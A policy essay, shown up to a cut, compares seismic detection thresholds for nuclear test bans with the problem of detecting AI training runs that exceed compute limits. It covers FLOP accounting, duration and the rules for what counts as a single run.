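# Why seismic monitoring of nuclear tests is a poor model for detecting hidden AI training runs

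## Nuclear test monitoring and AI training in brief

Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests detects underground nuclear explosions from a distance by the waves they send through the ground. Together with other sensors, it lets governments check whether a state is keeping to a treaty that limits or bans nuclear testing, even without that state's help. People who want international limits on the training of very large artificial intelligence (AI) models have looked to nuclear arms control for precedents. The test bans are an obvious precedent because outsiders can detect a forbidden test even when it takes place deep inside another country's territory.

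### The test-ban treaties

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the first test-ban treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (Centre for International Law, 1963) forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and in any other environment if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. Underground tests remained lawful if their debris stayed within those borders, largely because Washington and Moscow could not agree on on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that dispute. None of the treaty's five articles provides for verification.

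In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy of an explosion expressed as a weight of TNT. Each side was to check compliance using its national technical means, which are monitoring tools, such as satellites, that work without the monitored state's help. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit even though the treaty had not been ratified. They agreed new protocols with additional verification provisions only in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Of the test bans, it is the closest in form to what people now propose for AI, because it limits the size of an act and allows smaller acts of the same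 kind. Enforcing such a limit requires measuring an explosion as well as detecting it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian, at any yield. It is not yet in force because, under the treaty text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia has also signed, but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Support is broad elsewhere. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the Vienna body preparing to verify the treaty, reports in *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) that Tonga became the 179th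 state to ratify in July 2026.

The restraint the treaty expresses has lately looked less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*), and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both countries deny.

### The International Monitoring System

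The treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The CTBTO has built most of it, even though the treaty is not yet in force. The complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes four monitoring technologies, including seismic monitoring, which has two tiers of stations.

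| Network | Stations | What the stations sense |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves through the ground, with data sent to Vienna continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | The same waves; analysts call on these data once the primary network has detected an event |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the atmosphere too low for human hearing |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

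Around nine-tenths of these facilities are running. Seismology is the most important monitoring method because states now test underground. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the US government, found no known test in any other environment since a Chinese atmospheric explosion in 1980.

The best evidence that the network works is that the IMS detected all six tests North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Member states had the time, place, depth and magnitude of the explosions within two hours, according to the CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*. North Korea has never signed the treaty, so detection did not depend on its consent. Six tests are a small sample, though, and a state that announces its tests is making little effort to hide them.

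The National Research Council lists four monitoring tasks in order. Detection means concluding that an event has occurred, and location means working out where. Identification, which seismologists also call discrimination, separates explosions from earthquakes and other sources. Attribution, which the Council groups with characterisation, means working out how large a suspected explosion was (its yield is estimated from the strength of the seismic waves), whether it was nuclear or chemical, and who was responsible.

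The CTBTO itself performs only the first two of these. Its data centre passes raw and analysed data to member states, and it can screen out events that are very likely earthquakes. But the treaty leaves states to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion, and no international official has the job of ruling on a charge such as Trump's. IMS data give everyone a common starting point, and states also use their own national technical means. The Council judged the American ones superior to the IMS, but noted that most of their evidence is secret, which limits its use in diplomacy.

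The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, in which a team would follow up on data from the remote sensors by looking for evidence on the ground. The sensors are already in place, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

### What a training run is

The AI models behind chatbots and software agents consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. A training run is the computation that adjusts the weights. Thousands of specialised chips, in one data centre or several, share the work and exchange intermediate results over fast network links.

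Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. The software calculates how each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The chips repeat this over trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning typically comes later, when the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

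The operator periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and anything else needed to continue the run. A training run can therefore stop and resume later, on the same chips or different ones.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. It leaves the weights unchanged. The same chips can do both training and inference, and the two overlap, since the model's attempts during reinforcement learning are themselves inference. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that training with the algorithms of 2025 needs far more communication bandwidth than inference does.

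### Why the limits are in FLOP

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

For pre-training, a standard rule of thumb gives the total as

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

Training a model with one trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP, which makes it a convenient reference run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion FLOP per second and draws about one kilowatt with its supporting equipment. If the chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, the reference run takes about 8,000 of them for a year or 32,000 for three months, because the FLOP total fixes only the product of chips and time. The three-month version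 draws about 32 megawatts.

A compute threshold is a total number of FLOP above which an agreement forbids or regulates a training run. Proposals differ on the number and on what should happen when a run crosses it. Daley's test case is a pact in which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation, and could carry it out only under monitoring. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines that an independent safety auditor would have to approve such a run.

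Negotiators would presumably prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can yet measure these from a model's weights in a way that would satisfy a suspicious foreign government. The available substitute is to limit computation, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for choosing it. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, need computation, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because it requires large physical installations. It is excludable because a government can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, manufacturing about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

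A developer can also use the rule of thumb to estimate the total before the run starts, so an agreement can require notice. The total is still a proxy for capability, because as algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Baker therefore says that a threshold should ideally come with a procedure for updating it.

### The analogy as an argument

Reduced to its steps, the case for treating test-ban monitoring as a model for AI runs as follows:

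1. Outsiders could verify test bans from afar because nuclear tests are physically large events.
2. Training a frontier model is also physically large: it takes tens of thousands of chips, buildings to hold them and tens of megawatts of power or more.
3. Outsiders should therefore be able to verify limits on frontier training from afar.

The second step is sound within limits, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's version of it is narrower than the argument needs. The Board claims only that large computing installations are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which are themselves hard to monitor. It lists human audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection as routes to verification, but not sensing from abroad. Daley likewise calls data centres and their power sources visible infrastructure, but relies on logs of chip activity that an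 agreement would compel operators to produce.

Most of the detailed work on verifying AI agreements borrows from arms control in this selective way. Baker offers the fullest comparison, covering nonproliferation treaties, the agreements between Washington and Moscow on missiles and warheads, and the test bans. Baker reports that test-ban verification relies mainly on distant sensors, and counts the IMS among the systems with no known major failure. But Baker's proposal for AI does not draw on the seismic network. It combines mechanisms built into chips, inspections to confirm that those mechanisms are present and intact, and records of who holds which chips, modeled on the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. Baker's optimism about this approach is conditional on substantial technical and political preparation.

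The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) follows that pattern when its inspectors check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use, and other proposals also draw on its work. The draft treaty on superintelligence likens its monitoring of AI chips to IAEA safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts the agency's practice of checking a facility's design during construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room full of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to remote sensing. It suggests that satellites and energy-use data might flag unauthorised computing clusters, but as a possible supplement to physical audits, reports from the chips and identity checks on cloud customers.

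Some authors are more doubtful about how far any precedent applies to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds it hard to verify that chips are not carrying out large training runs, and observes that closer access for inspectors would help but would reduce privacy and security. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) praises the radiation detectors that inspectors used to tell missile types apart under a 1987 treaty, and says that AI has nothing analogous. However, it is discussing the prediction of harmful behaviour, which is harder than measuring the size of a training run. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", meaning that arms control offers ways of thinking about observation, intrusion and tolerable doubt, but rivals in AI may not share the interest in restraint that some nuclear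 agreements relied on.

None of these works relies on the three-step argument, because of a problem with its first step. An underground test is large, but it also releases its energy in a fraction of a second, at a single point, into rock that carries the disturbance to instruments in other countries. Size is only one of seven conditions that make a seismic detection threshold meaningful, and a training run could match a nuclear test in size without meeting most of the others.

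## What makes a detection threshold meaningful

A detection threshold is the smallest event that a monitoring system will detect with a stated probability. Every seismic network has one, because the signal from a small enough explosion is lost in the ground's normal vibration. This threshold is different from the limit written into a treaty. Explosions near the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty are easy to detect from abroad, but their yield was hard to measure. The comprehensive ban forbids nuclear explosions of any size, so some forbidden explosions will always be too small for a network to detect.

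The same distinction applies to AI. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a legal limit. A detection threshold would be the smallest training run, in FLOP, that outsiders could expect to detect. Governments could agree on the legal limit without anyone knowing the detection threshold.

### The definition

The National Research Council requires that the network detect the event with 90 percent confidence and that enough stations detect it to estimate where it happened. The Council's maps of the IMS use a minimum of three stations. To locate an event, analysts search for the latitude, longitude, depth and starting time that best explain when the waves reached each station. An earlier National Academy of Sciences review, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), notes that analysts typically need at least three stations to give a margin of error for these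 estimates.

The definition needs a probability because background noise varies. Wind, ocean waves and even rush-hour traffic shake the ground, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. A signal has to stand out from that motion, so a station may register an explosion on a calm day and miss an identical one in a storm. The threshold is harder to meet when several stations must detect the explosion. If only three were in range, and the noise at each varied independently, each would need about a 96.5 percent chance of detecting the explosion for all three to do so 90 percent of the time (0.965³ ≈ 0.90). With more stations in range, each could have a lower chance, because not all of them would have to detect it.

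The stated probability of detection makes an absence of detections informative. Suppose a network detects nine in ten explosions of a given size. If a state carried out three of them, the chance that all three would go undetected is one in a thousand, assuming the misses were independent. A year without detections is therefore good evidence that no such series took place. Without the stated probability, it could equally mean that the instruments were too weak.

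### From magnitude to yield

Seismometers record ground motion, whereas treaties count kilotons, so analysts have to convert one into the other. They start from the body-wave magnitude, mb, a logarithmic measure taken from waves that pass through the Earth's interior. One unit of magnitude corresponds to a tenfold difference in the amplitude of the waves. The National Research Council gives the relation to yield as

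mb = A + B log Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. For most past tests above about one kiloton, B is 0.75. The value of A depends on how well the rock between the explosion and the stations carries the waves. It is 4.45 for the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan and for Lop Nor, the Chinese one, but only 4.05 for Nevada, where unusually hot rock beneath the site absorbs much of the energy.

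A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45 in Kazakhstan and 4.05 in Nevada. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield, so a 150-kiloton explosion is 1.63 higher in each place, at about 6.1 and 5.7.

B is less than 1 because testers usually bury larger devices deeper, where, according to the National Academy of Sciences, less of the energy goes into seismic waves. Doubling the yield therefore raises the magnitude by only 0.23. Small errors in magnitude also become larger errors in yield, so a magnitude 0.1 too high makes the yield estimate about 36 percent too high. The 0.75 slope also implies that testers bury very small devices at very shallow depths. The National Research Council thinks this unlikely, so below magnitude 4 it uses B = 1.0, the value for explosions that are all at the same depth. This gives larger yield estimates for these small explosions, and so a more cautious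 view of what the network can detect.

### The published thresholds

The National Research Council's 2012 figures depend heavily on how close the instruments are to the explosion. The yields apply to a device in close contact with hard rock, where the rock absorbs the energy efficiently.

| Monitoring | Distance from the explosion | Magnitude (mb) | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Typically more than 3,200 km | 3.8 | 200 tons |
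| Regional | Less than about 1,600 km | 2.8 | 20 tons |
| At a test site | On the site, by agreement with the host | 2.2 | 5 tons |

The regional figure describes American monitoring of countries that particularly concern Washington, and does not hold everywhere. The test-site figure describes what a future agreement between two governments might allow.

A magnitude threshold can also correspond to different yields, depending on how well the rock carries seismic waves. The Council put the worldwide threshold for the IMS primary stations operating in 2007 at magnitude 3.8. That is equivalent to 220 tons where the rock carries waves well, as in North Korea and most of Russia, and 560 tons where it carries them poorly, as in Iran. The threshold for Asia, Europe and North Africa was lower, at magnitude 3.4, which is equivalent to 90 tons in the first kind of rock and 220 tons in the second.

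The newest official figure is higher. The CTBTO (2026) said on 6 February 2026 that the IMS can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This need not mean that the network has become worse since 2012, because a single worldwide figure has to allow for unfavourable rock, and 500 tonnes is close to the Council's 560. A CTBTO statement eleven days later gave the same figure for a harder task, identifying events as consistent with a nuclear explosion. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that, for waves recorded at long range, identification needs about half a magnitude unit more than detection, or roughly three times the yield for small explosions.

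Analysts can check such figures against the network's own records. The number of earthquakes rises at a predictable rate as magnitude falls, so if the count in a catalogue drops below that trend, the network has begun to miss events. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applied this test to more than 5,000 events in a region that includes Lop Nor and found the catalogue complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, or some 350 tons by the Council's formula. That is well above the Council's 3.4 for Asia. However, the catalogue contained only events found by routine processing, and a large share of the missing ones may still be recoverable from the recordings. Matching new signals against those of earlier events nearby can lower the threshold by about a factor of ten.

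A monitoring network may still detect explosions below its threshold, but it is more likely to miss them. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, said the organisation is "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

### The seven conditions

These figures are meaningful because underground explosions and the ground they shake have seven features that are easy to take for granted. In the list, "limited quantity" means whatever the agreement restricts, such as energy in a test ban or FLOP in a limit on training runs.

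1. The limited quantity is released at one moment.
2. It is released at one place.
3. The size of the signal tracks the size of the limited quantity.
4. The signal leaves the territory without the host's help.
5. The physics of the source separates it from lookalikes.
6. The background is steady, and monitors have measured it.
7. A specific physical trace can remain.

A threshold can survive some weakness in any of these, but each failure takes away something different.

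### One release, one number

Because a nuclear device releases its energy almost instantly, a detection threshold can be stated as a yield and a probability, without a duration. A slower release of energy can occur without seismic activity. In the summer of 1999, seven GPS stations around the border between British Columbia and Washington State briefly reversed their usual direction of movement. Dragert, Wang and James (2001) concluded that a fault had slipped about two centimetres over an area of 50 by 300 kilometres. The slip was equivalent to a magnitude 6.7 earthquake but produced no seismic activity. According to *Earthquakes in Slow Motion*, a news item from the US National Science Foundation, such an event can release as much energy over several weeks as a magnitude 7.0 earthquake releases in a minute.

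Magnitude 6.7 is far above any threshold in the table, although it is measured on a slightly different scale. If nuclear devices could release their energy over weeks, a treaty partner would learn very little from a 200-ton threshold. Seismologists would need a separate threshold for every duration, and they might have none for slow enough releases.

A detection threshold for an activity spread across many sites would apply to each part separately, not to the total. A seismic network, for example, works event by event, grouping signals that appear to come from a common source. Ten explosions of 15 kilotons at widely separated sites would release 150 kilotons in total, but in Kazakhstan's geology each would have a magnitude of about 5.3. The stations would easily detect all ten, but their records would not show that the explosions belonged to one programme or that their yields should be added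 together.

With a single location, investigators can also usually tell whose territory an explosion took place on, and inspectors know where to look. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, with no side longer than 50 kilometres, so seismologists aim to locate events at least that precisely.

The earlier treaties included rules about the timing and location of explosions. Under the 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), several explosions at a test site count as one test if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. Their combined yield counts towards the 150-kiloton limit. The protocol also requires the two governments to agree on verification before either sets off two tests of more than 35 kilotons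 less than two seconds apart.

The companion *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) had to cover engineering projects that might use several devices in quick succession. It treats explosions as a group if each follows the last within five seconds and their sites can be connected by lines of at most 40 kilometres each. A group's total yield may exceed 150 kilotons, up to a limit of 1,500, only if the other side can identify each explosion and determine its yield. For groups above 150 kilotons, the protocol allows the verifying side to install a local seismic network, so the negotiators did not rely on distant stations alone when the energy came from several points over several seconds.

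The last requirement for a usable threshold is that larger explosions produce larger signals in a predictable way. Magnitude and yield are related predictably in familiar geology. The National Research Council reports that magnitudes for explosions in hard rock, in salt or below the water table differ by only about 0.1 either way once analysts correct for the path the waves take. But the National Academy of Sciences warns that the yield behind a given magnitude can be ten or more times smaller in clay or water than in hard rock, and ten or more times larger in soft rock. Without a stable relation, a network could still detect an event, but no one could say whether the event had crossed a limit or how large an event the network might have missed.

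### A signal that the host cannot withhold

A few well-placed seismic stations can monitor a large country from outside its borders, because seismic waves that travel through the deep Earth weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source. In 1985 an array of seismometers in Norway recorded a 0.25-kiloton Soviet explosion from 3,800 kilometres away. The signal was about 30 times stronger than the noise, and the Office of Technology Assessment inferred that the array could have detected much smaller explosions at that distance.

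Access still helps. After the Soviet Union broke up, researchers obtained recordings from stations in Central Asia, much closer to the Kazakh test site. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the recordings revealed 26 nuclear explosions that distant monitoring had not recognised, most of them under one kiloton. The Academy counts 340 underground tests at the site between 1961 and 1989. Outsiders had missed a noticeable number of small tests but had documented most of the programme without Soviet cooperation.

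If the signal stayed inside the country, any detection threshold would depend on what data the host chose to share, and outsiders' failure to detect a test would no longer be independent evidence that none had occurred. The five-ton figure for monitoring at a test site already has this weakness, since a government could refuse to let the instruments in.

### Tying the signal to the forbidden act

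A network that detects every event above magnitude 3.8 is of little use for a test ban if nobody can tell which events are explosions. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, whereas in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, and seismologists can look for the effects of that difference in the waves. If explosions and earthquakes produced the same waves, every earthquake above the threshold would be a possible violation, and a state that had tested could always blame an earthquake.

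A current dispute shows that monitors can detect an event without establishing whether it was a nuclear test. In February 2026 the United States publicly accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that China denied it. The CTBTO confirmed that the IMS had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart that day. Both were far below its 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said that these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Tokyo research institute JIIA, places the coordinates more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nor test site. That distance weakens the accusation somewhat but does not rule out a test elsewhere.

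The probability in a threshold also holds only for a particular background. Seismologists can calculate it because they have decades of records of station noise and regional earthquakes, and neither changes much from year to year. If the noise doubled, a signal would have to be about twice as strong (0.3 magnitude units) to stand out, and the global threshold would rise from 200 tons to about 400. If the noise kept doubling, any published threshold would soon be out of date. If nobody had measured the noise, seismologists would have no basis for the 90 percent figure.

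Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. The National Academy of Sciences states that a deeply buried chemical charge, fired all at once, is seismically no different from a small nuclear explosion. Radioactive material distinguishes the two, and it may escape into the air or stay underground, where inspectors could look for it. According to the National Research Council, confirming a nuclear test near the detection threshold would probably require such debris or even an on-site inspection. The condition requires only that a trace *can* remain, because some tests release nothing that distant instruments detect. If nuclear explosions never left a trace specific to them, a government accused of a small test could claim that it had set off conventional explosives, and no physical evidence could disprove the claim.

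### Imperfect thresholds with known errors

Someone who favours the seismic model for AI could object that this standard is too high. Geology alters seismic signals, and a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. If a seismic threshold can be useful despite these problems, perhaps a rough threshold for training runs could be too.

Errors in seismic monitoring have caused political trouble. American analysts originally worked out the relation between magnitude and yield from US and French tests and calibrated it for Nevada. Under the formula, a Soviet test in Kazakhstan of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1, but anyone who used the Nevada value of A without correction would calculate a yield of about 510 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that failure to allow properly for differences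 between the sites had led to overestimates of Soviet yields and false claims of cheating. That same year, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations of the 150-kiloton limit.

However, seismologists could estimate this bias from the geology and the waves. In joint experiments in 1988, the two governments each measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the results showed that the seismologists' estimate had been essentially correct.

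Random error remains after such a correction, but it has a known size. The Office of Technology Assessment described American yield estimates at the time as uncertain by a factor of two. In 95 cases out of 100, the true yield would lie between half and double the best estimate, or between 75 and 300 kilotons for an estimate of 150. Combining independent methods narrows the range. If each has a factor-of-two uncertainty, the combined factor for n methods is 2^(1/√n), or about 1.6 for two and 1.5 for three. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the methods share, which is why calibration at the test site matters. With calibration, the Office expected a factor of about 1.3, which would narrow the range for the same estimate to roughly 115 to 195 kilotons.

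A state cannot safely exploit random error, because it cannot know in advance which way the error will fall. If a state tested at 225 kilotons, 50% above the 150-kiloton limit, and the uncertainty factor were 1.5, the estimate would come out at or below the limit only about one time in 40. The chance that all its tests would look legal shrinks with every further test of that size.

Knowing the size of the error also protects states that comply. The Office found that about ten of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could, depending on the method, have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. Both results were what random error would produce if both countries were observing the limit.

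Muffling is a harder problem, since a state would do it deliberately to make an explosion look smaller. Even so, researchers can measure its effect. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes a recent American experiment that used conventional explosives to improve detection of muffled tests. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that no method of evasion was credible above 10 kilotons, even for a state determined to cheat. It thought external stations could detect and identify unconcealed Soviet explosions of around one kiloton. Allowing for concealment therefore raised the threshold roughly tenfold but did not eliminate it.

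The main difference between a poor threshold and no threshold is that a poor one still lets governments estimate what they could miss. The Office accepted that any network would have some yield below which it could not monitor with high confidence. It held that a complete test ban could still be worthwhile if undetected tests below that yield mattered less than the treaty's benefits. Governments can make that judgment only because seismologists can tell them roughly how large an undetected test could be. A rough threshold for training runs would also be useful if someone could estimate how large a run might escape detection and how likely it was to do so.

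## An instant explosion and a training run that lasts months

A nuclear explosion meets the first of the seven conditions almost perfectly. Its yield is the total energy it releases, but it releases all of that energy at once, so instruments that record the explosion record all of the quantity being limited.

A compute threshold also limits a total, but an outside sensor can at best measure how hard a data centre is working at a given moment, for example from the power it draws or the heat it gives off. To turn that rate into a total, an outsider has to know how long the work has been going on and how much of it belongs to the same training run.

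### The reference run in chips, days and megawatts

The size of a training run is

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula. If the number of chips changes during training, developers apply it to each period separately and add up the results.

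An H100 running at 40 percent of 990 trillion FLOP per second performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the reference run requires about 2.9 million chip-days however long it lasts.

| Duration | Chips | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 97,000 | 97 MW | 70 GWh |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 32 MW | 70 GWh |
| 1 year | 8,000 | 8 MW | 70 GWh |

Seventy gigawatt-hours is the energy of a 60-kiloton explosion. In Kazakhstan's geology, an explosion of that size would have a magnitude of about 5.8, and its waves would be about 100 times as strong as those at the global detection threshold of 3.8. The training run releases the same amount of energy, but as waste heat, and the year-long version takes about six days to release each kiloton's worth.

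These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, a steady pace with no lost work, and a constant draw of one kilowatt per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer who could train entirely in 8 bits might need half as many chips. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation in its worked examples, which would reduce the total to 2.3 million chip-days. Newer chips also do more work per kilowatt-hour. These differences change the chip and energy figures, but a developer could still use fewer chips by training for longer.

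The reference run is large by legal standards but no longer extreme. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the legal thresholds as 10^26 FLOP in California and New York and 10^25 in the European Union. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, puts the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. But much smaller runs now produce very capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic now favours a regulatory threshold of 10^25. At that level, every chip and power figure in the table would be a tenth as large, and 800 chips could finish a run in a year.

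### A limited total and an observed rate

Suppose outsiders know that a 32-megawatt data centre is training a model. The run would reach 10^25 FLOP after nine days, 10^26 after 90 days and 10^27 after 900 days. The building would look the same and draw the same power on each of those dates. No distinct physical event occurs when the run crosses a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because the operation that takes the total past the limit is just like the one before it.

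European law deals with this by requiring developers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. That works for a regulator who can demand the developer's plan, but a foreign government watching from outside has only the rate of computation to go on.

A detection threshold in FLOP therefore depends on how long the run lasts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives 10 megawatts as the limit for satellites. If outsiders could reliably notice only sites above that limit, the largest run they might miss would be about 10^25 FLOP over one month and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over one year.

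Negotiators could limit computing speed instead of total compute. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can express a compute threshold in FLOP per second, which is closer to what a sensor can register. But to rule out the year-long reference run, the cap would have to be below the speed of 8,000 H100s, and it would then apply to every cluster of that size, whatever its use. A slower cluster could still reach 10^26 FLOP in two years, so a speed cap limits total compute only if something also limits how long a run can last.

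### Why training adds up and explosions do not

A nuclear device cannot be set off a tenth at a time over several months, so ten small explosions are ten small tests, whatever their combined yield. The testers' knowledge does accumulate from one test to the next. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* addresses this only through a promise to keep the number of tests to a minimum. It gives no figure for the minimum and does not cap the combined yield of separate tests.

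Training, by contrast, is cumulative, because a checkpoint preserves the work already done. Epoch AI notes that, with some engineering effort, developers can add new chips partway through a run. Interruptions are also routine. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook for Meta's OPT language model, whose engineers could not train continuously for more than a day or two on 128 machines because of hardware failures. An outsider who sees a site go quiet for a month and then start up again cannot conclude that the run's total computation has gone back to zero.

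Nuclear negotiators did once limit the combined yield of several explosions, in the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*. When a group of explosions totals more than 150 kilotons, the treaty gives the other side the right to have observers at the site, who can measure each explosion's yield from the speed of its shock wave close to the device. A 1976 U.S. State Department document called this a "singular breakthrough in arms control", because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its territory. The treaty provided for observers even though the sum was fairly easy, since explosions more than five seconds apart did not belong to the same group. Enforcing a limit on training would require adding up work separated by weeks or months.

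### What counts as one run

Any such sum needs a rule about what to include. The 1990 protocol defines a single test using only time and distance, with limits of a tenth of a second and a two-kilometre circle. For AI, the equivalent rule has to be based on the history of a set of weights, and that history exists only in the developer's records.

The European Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run and including all later development by the same company, even after release. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, therefore adds to the model's total computation. Continual training does too, so a developer who kept updating the same weights for long enough would eventually cross any threshold. The general principle is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and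 trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible.

The total excludes, among other things, failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one, is harder to account for. The Commission counts the computation the older model uses to generate non-public training data, but not the computation used to train the older model. If an agreement with a limit of 10^26 FLOP adopted this rule, a developer could spend 9 × 10^25 on a large model and another 2 × 10^25 on distilling it. Neither model would exceed the limit on its own, though their combined computation would. Counting the older model in full would also be awkward, because a developer who distilled 20 small models from it would have to report the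 same large run 20 times.

Counting the training computation becomes more complicated when another firm modifies the model. In Europe, that firm normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. California instead requires a developer that starts from an earlier model to count the original run as well as any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning it adds. One draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, lower than its limit of 10^24 FLOP for any training run.

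Whichever rule negotiators choose, it would miss a good deal if it left out the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) makes a related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed basing common limits partly on this measure, but it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later.

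Another approach is to account for all of a developer's computing instead of defining runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes records that a data centre could use to show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden run. The reference run needs about 70 million chip-hours. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every chip-hour by purpose. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

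This kind of accounting suits a cumulative limit much better than remote sensing does, but it depends on access to the developer's logs. Even with those logs, a developer cannot always give an exact figure, and the Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 percent.

### How far a run can stretch

Even a small cluster could reach any total amount of compute if a training run could last indefinitely, but in practice slow runs fall behind. A developer who starts early has more time to compute but commits to older chips and algorithms, so a rival who starts later can overtake it.

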